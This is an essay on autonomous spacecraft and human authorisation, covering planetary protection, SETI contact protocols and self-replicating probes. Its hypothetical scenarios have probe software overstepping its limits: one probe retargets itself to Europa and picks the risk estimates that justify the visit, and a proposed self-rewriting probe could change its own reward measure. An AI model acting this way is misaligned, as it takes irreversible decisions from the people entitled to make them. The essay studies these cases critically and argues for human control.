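People can usually correct a poor choice made by software later, by observing again or sending another spacecraft. But nobody could remove Earth microbes that had spread under the ice of a distant moon, withdraw a signal that another civilisation had received, or call back a probe that was copying itself around another star. Irreversible decisions like these would also affect many people who had no say in them, so even a reliable system would need somebody's authorisation to act.

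### Planetary protection

Planetary protection means keeping Earth life off other worlds and keeping harmful material from those worlds off the Earth. Article IX of the Outer Space Treaty obliges States to avoid harmful contamination, and the Committee on Space Research (COSPAR), an international scientific body, publishes a voluntary standard to help them comply. In the latest version of its *Policy on Planetary Protection*, COSPAR (2026) sorts missions into five categories:

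| Category | Missions | Main demands |
|---|---|---|
| I | Any mission to a body of no direct interest for the origin of life, such as Jupiter's moon Io | Little or nothing |
| II | Any mission to a body of interest where contamination is unlikely to spoil later research, such as a comet, Venus or Jupiter | Short documents: a plan, and reports before launch, after launch, after the encounter and at the end |
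| III | Flybys and orbiters of Mars and most icy worlds | Fuller documents, clean rooms, a limit on the chance of an impact, and sometimes fewer microbes on board |
| IV | Landers on those bodies | Microbe counts, a calculation of the contamination risk and, where necessary, partial sterilisation |
| V | Any mission that brings samples back, in addition to its outbound category | For risky samples, sealed containment, no crash on return, and tests before release |

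Contamination on the outward journey is mainly a concern for science. If a lander carried bacteria to Europa, an icy moon of Jupiter, scientists who later found life there might be unable to tell whether it was native.

The 2026 version of COSPAR's planetary protection policy has new rules for icy worlds, which it defines as nearly round bodies with an outer layer made mostly of water ice. It lists 27 known or suspected icy worlds. Missions to them start in Category III or IV. A team can move its mission to Category II by showing that the chance of any part of the craft reaching somewhere warmer than −28 °C within 1,000 years is below 1 in 10,000. No known Earth organism can reproduce below that temperature. ESA's JUICE qualified for its visit to Ganymede because material from the surface would take at least 7,000 years to sink to a depth that warm. Qualifying would be very difficult for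 missions to Europa and Enceladus, because water may lie close to the surface there and escape in plumes.

### A comet probe that turns towards Europa

Suppose a company sends a probe to a comet beyond Jupiter, using a flyby of Jupiter to gain speed. Comets and Jupiter are both in Category II, so the company files its documents and nobody counts the microbes on board. Two hundred days before the probe reaches Jupiter, its software detects a plume of water rising from Europa. The software ranks flying through the plume as a higher priority than reaching the comet, and changes the probe's speed by 40 m/s. Ignoring gravity, this shifts the probe's position by about 690,000 km over the 200 days, roughly the distance between Jupiter and Europa.

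The craft is now on a Category III mission. The company would have to show that the chance of delivering a living organism to somewhere warmer than −28 °C within 1,000 years is below 1 in 10,000. In simplified form, the expected number of such organisms is

n = p × N × s × w

The expected number of live organisms that a craft delivers to a habitable place on Europa is n = pNsw, where p is the chance that the craft hits Europa, N is the number of organisms on board at launch, s is the fraction that survive the flight and impact, and w is the fraction of survivors that reach a warm enough place in time. The chance of delivering at least one cannot be higher than n. Suppose N is a million, s is 1 in 100,000 and w is 1 in 1,000. With a 2% chance of impact, n is 0.0002, twice the limit of 0.0001. If engineers had cleaned the craft down to 10,000 organisms before launch, n would be 0.000002, but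 they can't clean it after launch.

With these invented figures, the software could meet the limit by flying higher, which would reduce the chance of impact to below 1%. But nobody knows s and w well for Europa, and the software that selects the plume as a target would also be choosing the values that permit the visit. COSPAR asks for conservative estimates of poorly known quantities, and someone with no stake in the visit should make them.

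COSPAR's policy has no clause on a spacecraft that picks a new destination in flight. The nearest precedent concerns samples. If new evidence during a mission moves a sample into the restricted class, and the spacecraft can't return it safely, the team should abandon the sample and keep the spacecraft away from the Earth and the Moon. By the same reasoning, a spacecraft that can't meet the standard for a new target should stay away from that target.

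A regulator could categorise a self-directing craft by the most sensitive body it can reach, whatever destination its owners name, but cleaning every comet probe to the standard for Europa would be expensive. It would be cheaper to require a separate onboard check that keeps the craft a minimum distance from every body in a stricter category than comets. The software could then choose freely among comets.

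The list of protected bodies would also need updating. When NASA launched Cassini towards Saturn in 1997, nobody knew that Enceladus had an ocean that vents into space. Cassini discovered the plume in 2005. In 2017, while the spacecraft still had enough propellant to steer, its controllers sent it into Saturn so that it could never hit Enceladus or Titan. Software working from a list made in 1997 would have had no basis for that decision.

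Contamination would harm researchers everywhere, while the company would gain most from the visit. The State that authorises the mission should therefore continue to decide the category, using the broad scientific advice that COSPAR recommends. Interstellar objects will need such advice too, because COSPAR's tables don't list them. To decide whether a sample needs containment, COSPAR asks six questions, such as whether the body ever had liquid water. For a newly found interstellar object, the answer to all six would probably be "uncertain", which would require full containment.

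### Principles for a confirmed detection

Astronomers who search for extraterrestrial intelligence (SETI) have had a protocol since 1989 for what to do if they find it. The current version is the International Academy of Astronautics' *Declaration of Principles Concerning the Conduct of the Search for Extraterrestrial Intelligence* (2026), which replaced one from 2010. It applies to technosignatures, which are observable evidence of alien technology, such as a narrow-band radio signal or an artefact like an alien craft passing through the Solar System.

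A discoverer should first try to confirm the evidence through independent observations by more than one organisation at several facilities. Researchers don't have to announce these checks while they are under way, but they should clearly label speculation. Once the investigators agree that the evidence is real, the discoverers should promptly inform the public, other scientists and the UN Secretary-General. They should also publish a peer-reviewed report with the data and archive the data in at least two places.

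The International Academy of Astronautics says nobody should reply to a signal from extraterrestrial intelligence until international consultations, held through the UN and other broadly representative bodies, have considered whether to reply and what to say. It leaves the procedure for these consultations to a separate agreement, and progress on one has been slow. The academy's SETI committee drafted rules for replies in 1995 and took them to the UN's space committee in 2000, according to *SETI Post-Detection Protocols* (2025).

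The International Academy of Astronautics (2026) reports that more than 350 researchers and practitioners took part in the latest update of its SETI declaration. But the declaration is guidance for SETI participants, and the academy can't enforce it against a space agency or a mining company. It also has no provision on sending a probe. A silent flyby isn't obviously a reply, but it would reveal that somebody had built the spacecraft and knew where to aim it.

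### Signs of technology, with a probe within reach

Suppose that in 2035 a monitoring system detects a narrow-band radio signal from an interstellar object, and a second telescope detects it too. A standby probe can reach the object if it departs within nine days, and would fly past the object at 60 km/s five months later. The object will never return. The software has access to the command uplink and recommends sending the probe at once.

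One argument for a prompt visit is that governments would be very unlikely to agree before the nine-day deadline, so waiting for a full international consultation would amount to deciding not to go. A visit would also help with the confirmation that the academy asks for, since a camera at close range could settle questions that astronomers using telescopes might argue about for decades. If the signal turned out to be interference, the probe would still return the first close pictures of an interstellar object. Not sending the probe wouldn't keep humanity hidden, because radio and radar signals have been leaving the Earth for about a century.

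One argument for consulting first is that anyone aboard the object might mistake an approaching probe for a weapon. A 500-kg craft travelling towards them at 60 km/s carries as much energy as 215 tonnes of TNT, and they could not be sure it was harmless until it had passed. The chance of a hostile response may be tiny, but nobody can estimate it, and everyone on Earth would share the risk. Another argument is that most candidate detections will be false, so a rule of sending probes at once would use them up on ordinary comets.

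Deciding on departure and close approach separately would avoid much of this conflict. Departure commits the owners' own probe but doesn't yet commit anyone to contact, because the craft can still turn aside. Changing its velocity by 100 m/s ten days before the encounter would move its path by about 86,000 km. Governments would therefore have almost five months to consult instead of nine days.

The owners would have to agree beforehand what happens if the consultation reaches no conclusion. A cautious default would be for the probe to pass the object at 100,000 km and send it no signals, but this would lose a lot of scientific data. A camera that can see details of 10 metres from 1,000 km away could see only details of 1 km from 100,000 km, so a small object would appear as a single dot. If the object was natural, the mission would have lost its best pictures unnecessarily.

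The compromise has other weaknesses. The object might react to the departure, and people who have already sent a probe will want to use it. The probe would also need a command receiver, or an onboard rule that makes the wide pass the default. The software could still calculate the routes, keep both options open for as long as possible and prepare the departure for the owners' approval, without deciding how close to go.

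### Deciding for everyone

Expertise does not settle who should decide about contact. In Space.com's *How should we handle alien detection in a world of AI deepfakes*, the astronomer Michael Garrett says that astronomers should look for the evidence, but that society should decide what to do after a discovery. He doubts that scientists are better placed than anyone else to make that decision, and the same doubt applies to software trained on scientists' judgements.

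A common principle in political theory is that people should have a say in decisions that affect them. Applying this literally would require the consent of eight billion people, any of whom could block a visit. A UN decision would be more practical, though some governments in the UN don't represent their citizens well. The strongest reason for a shared decision is that separate decisions are biased towards action. If ten operators each had a suitable probe and an independent 5% chance of wrongly judging a close approach safe, there would be about a 40% chance that at least one would send its probe. The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg call this the unilateralist's curse.

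If all ten operators used the same program, the chance of a mistaken visit might fall back towards 5%, because they would all be right or wrong together. But if the program was wrong, no operator would have an independent judgement to challenge it.

### Messengers to other stars

A probe to another star would move the decision even further from the people responsible for it. In 1960 the radio astronomer Ronald Bracewell suggested that civilisations might contact each other through intelligent probes. Freitas (1980), in *A Self-Reproducing Interstellar Probe*, describes how one would work. The probe enters a planetary system, detects artificial radio signals and parks in orbit. It then repeats a transmission back to its source to attract attention, and language lessons follow. Each exchange with the local probe takes seconds, instead of the 200 years needed for an exchange with a civilisation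 100 light-years away.

Such a probe would have to make political decisions. Bracewell suggested that it might avoid stirring up rivalries by speaking through a competent worldwide organisation, and gave NASA as an example. Many governments would object to an American agency speaking for the Earth, and an alien probe might have no way of knowing that.

Hein and Baxter (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence for Interstellar Travel*, distinguish four types of AI probe:

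| Type | What it would do | What people would have to settle before launch |
|---|---|---|
| Explorer | Carry out a planned science mission in a system already studied from afar | The scientific goals and their order of priority |
| Philosopher | Devise its own research, test its own hypotheses and perhaps build more probes | Which goals it may set itself and what it must leave alone |
| Founder | Build habitats, alter planets and perhaps raise the first human colonists | Whether to settle the system at all, and how to bring up the children |
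| Ambassador | Handle first contact on humanity's behalf | What it may reveal, offer or do |

The last column is inferred from the tasks, although Hein and Baxter do propose that people publicly debate and agree on a contact policy before any Ambassador leaves.

The Explorer is closest to existing spacecraft, but its software would perform badly in surroundings unlike its training data. A Philosopher could adapt, but it would also choose its own purposes, which goes beyond autonomy. Hein and Baxter suggest a program that rewrites itself whenever it can prove that the change will bring higher rewards. It could even rewrite the measure of reward, and they leave open how anyone could keep such a machine from taking harmful actions.

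Hein and Baxter also argue that an Ambassador could never prove an encounter safe, because an alien AI would probably be more capable, and a weaker program can't in general prove that a stronger one will behave safely. This is a good reason not to expect a guarantee, but it doesn't show that every alien program would be impossible to check, since a powerful machine can write a short and simple one. They also infer that the two sides are unlikely to cooperate because their goals would differ. That doesn't follow, since traders who want different things can both gain from an exchange.

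None of these probes could yet reach another star in a reasonable time. At Voyager 1's speed, a flight to the nearest star would take about 75,000 years.

### Probes that copy themselves

A self-replicating probe would use local material to build copies of itself, which would travel on and do the same. The mathematician John von Neumann showed that machine replication is possible in principle. The machine needs a set of instructions I, a part A that copies the instructions and a part B that builds whatever they describe. If I describes both A and B, then

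I + A + B → a new I + a new A + a new B

Part A is essential. A machine that built a perfect copy of itself without copying the instructions would have sterile offspring.

Freitas worked out the first detailed design for a self-replicating interstellar probe. The probe, REPRO, would have a mass of 10.7 million tonnes, nearly all of it fusion fuel, and would fly to Barnard's Star, six light-years away, at 12% of the speed of light. There, a 443-tonne package called SEED would land on a moon of a giant planet. Over 500 years, SEED would build an automated factory, which would then produce one new REPRO every 500 years. Each copy would need 10 million tonnes of fuel from the giant planet's atmosphere.

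Freitas estimated the rest of the materials by scaling up an earlier starship study. For the factory equipment, he assumed roughly the same mix of chemical elements that American industry used in the 1970s. That was a reasonable way to check whether a planetary system contains enough of each element, but it doesn't show that a machine could mine, refine and assemble the materials. Freitas said the design was not a blueprint.

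*Near-Term Self-replicating Probes* (Borgue and Hein, 2020) describes a more modest design, a probe of about 70 kg that would collect metal from asteroids and print some of its own parts. It would mix metal powder with a binder, squeeze the mixture into shape and heat it until the metal fused.

| System | Made from asteroid material | Brought from Earth |
|---|---|---|
| Communications and control | Frames, connectors, antennas | Computers, chips, sensors, radios |
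| Power | Frames for the solar panels | Solar cells, electronics |
| Printing and mining | Mechanical parts | Circuits, cables, any lasers or lenses |
| Propulsion | Mechanical parts | Circuits, cables, some optics |

The probe could make about 70% of its own mass. The remaining parts are light but hard to produce. A printer for solar cells or electronics would weigh more than 100 kg, and the probe would then have to copy that printer too. The probe would also be confined to the Solar System, because it runs on sunlight, and asteroids contain too little uranium to fuel a reactor.

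The economic case for self-replicating probes is weak. A conventional probe, without mining and printing equipment, would weigh 25 kg, while each copy would still need 23 kg of parts from Earth, so each copy saves only 2 kg of launch mass. The first replicator is 45 kg heavier than a conventional probe, so it would take about 23 copies to make up the difference. Borgue and Hein estimate about 17, and neither number includes the cost of development.

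Borgue and Hein also said immature AI limited the design, and thought a probe like this could fly within ten years. AI has advanced quickly since 2020, and a language model has now planned drives on Mars. Manufacturing looks like the harder problem, because making microchips still requires a chip factory, however good the software is.

### Whether anyone would release them

In the early 1980s the physicist Frank Tipler used self-replicating probes to argue that intelligent aliens do not exist. A civilisation would have to pay only for the first probe, and that probe's descendants could explore the whole Galaxy in a small fraction of the Galaxy's age. In *Extraterrestrial intelligence, the debate continues*, Ornstein (1982) summarised Tipler's conclusion that if other civilisations existed, their machines would be so common that humans could not have missed them.

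Carl Sagan and William Newman replied in 1983 that a prudent civilisation would never build such machines, because they might multiply out of control and consume everything. If a 70-kg machine could copy itself completely and its numbers doubled every year, the machines would on paper use up the entire mass of the asteroid belt in about 65 years. Between the stars, distance would slow the growth. If REPRO's numbers doubled every 1,000 years, the probes would on paper outweigh all the Galaxy's stars within 110,000 years, but at 12% of the speed of light they would need more than 800,000 years to cross the Galaxy.

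Sagan and Newman gave a good reason not to release replicators, but their explanation for the silence works only if nearly every civilisation acts on that reason. If there had been 1,000 capable civilisations, each with a 1% chance of releasing them, at least one would almost certainly have done so. A release might not even take a whole civilisation, since *Galactic exploration by directed Self-Replicating Probes* (2012) suggests that a few idealistic individuals or groups might pay for the first probes themselves.

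Tipler's argument also has a gap, because it assumes that such probes can work. If no machine can copy itself completely from raw rock, we can't infer anything about aliens from the probes' absence. The dispute therefore can't establish whether humans could safely release a replicator.

### Limits on copying

The simplest way to limit copying is to make the machine depend on something it can't make. Borgue and Hein's probe would have this limit anyway, since if it left with computer chips for ten copies, it could make only ten. *To evolve or not to evolve* (Ellery and Eiben, 2019) proposes withholding certain scarce materials from replicators on the Moon, so that people could stop production by stopping supplies. Withholding materials works well near Earth but is useless around another star, where the probe has to find everything itself.

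Ellery (2022), in *Curbing the fruitfulness of self-replicating machines*, proposes giving each machine a replication counter, modelled on the limit to how many times most human cells can divide. Each new machine would inherit a lower count than its parent, and at zero its memory would degrade so that it could no longer reproduce. If each machine made two copies and replication stopped after ten generations, there could never be more than 2,047 machines, including the original.

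Cancer cells escape this limit, and machines might too. If each copying had a 1 in 10,000 chance of breaking the counter, the chance that at least one of the 2,046 copies could replicate without limit would be about 18%. A second safeguard, equally reliable and independent of the first, would reduce that to about 0.002%. Ellery agrees that replicators would need several layers of protection. But real safeguards may not be independent, because every copy would inherit the same design flaws.

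Ellery and Eiben would also stop replicators from learning or communicating with each other, and use error-correcting codes to keep their instructions from mutating. These measures conflict with the reason for sending an intelligent probe. A machine that can't learn is easier to trust, but it may be unable to adapt its mining to an unfamiliar planet.

Some fear that mutation could produce a probe that hunts other probes for parts. *Slingshot Dynamics for Self Replicating Probes and the Effect on Exploration Timescales* (2013) gives a reason to doubt this, because the hunter would be no faster than its prey and the probes would always be moving apart. That argument does not apply to a probe with a broken counter, which would need only rock to keep copying itself.

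### Control before departure

*More Recent Developments* quotes Tipler's claim that a self-replicating machine "can be instructed by radio to make the latest devices" after it arrives. Updating a distant machine is much easier than stopping one that has gone wrong, because an update can arrive late and still be useful.

A signal from Barnard's Star takes six years to reach Earth, and an order takes another six to get back. If the probes there doubled every year, one faulty machine would have multiplied to about 4,000 by the time the order arrived. REPRO would be easier to stop, because 12 years is a small part of its 500-year building cycle. But someone on Earth would have to keep listening for centuries, and the machines would have to obey an order from people born generations after launch.

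Chasing the probe would hardly help. If REPRO left at 12% of the speed of light and a faster craft followed ten years later at 15%, the second craft would take 40 years to catch up, and by then both would be close to Barnard's Star.

The most effective controls are those that people build into the probe before departure. These controls would have to set its purpose, the worlds it must not touch, its contact policy and the number of copies it may make. Instead of relying on an order to stop, they could require the probe to receive a new coded signal from Earth before making each copy. It would then stop copying if the radio failed or nobody was left to send the signal, although a fault in the probe could disable this safeguard.

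No State could promise to supervise such a mission for 500 years, and most of the people it affected would not have been born when it left. They can't consent, but the present generation can avoid making the decision for them unnecessarily. A passing interstellar object leaves only days or months to choose, but the nearest stars will still be within reach a century from now. Waiting might not delay exploration either. *The prospect of von Neumann probes*, Ellery's editorial on recent research, reports that faster craft would almost certainly overtake the slowest proposed probes within the next century.
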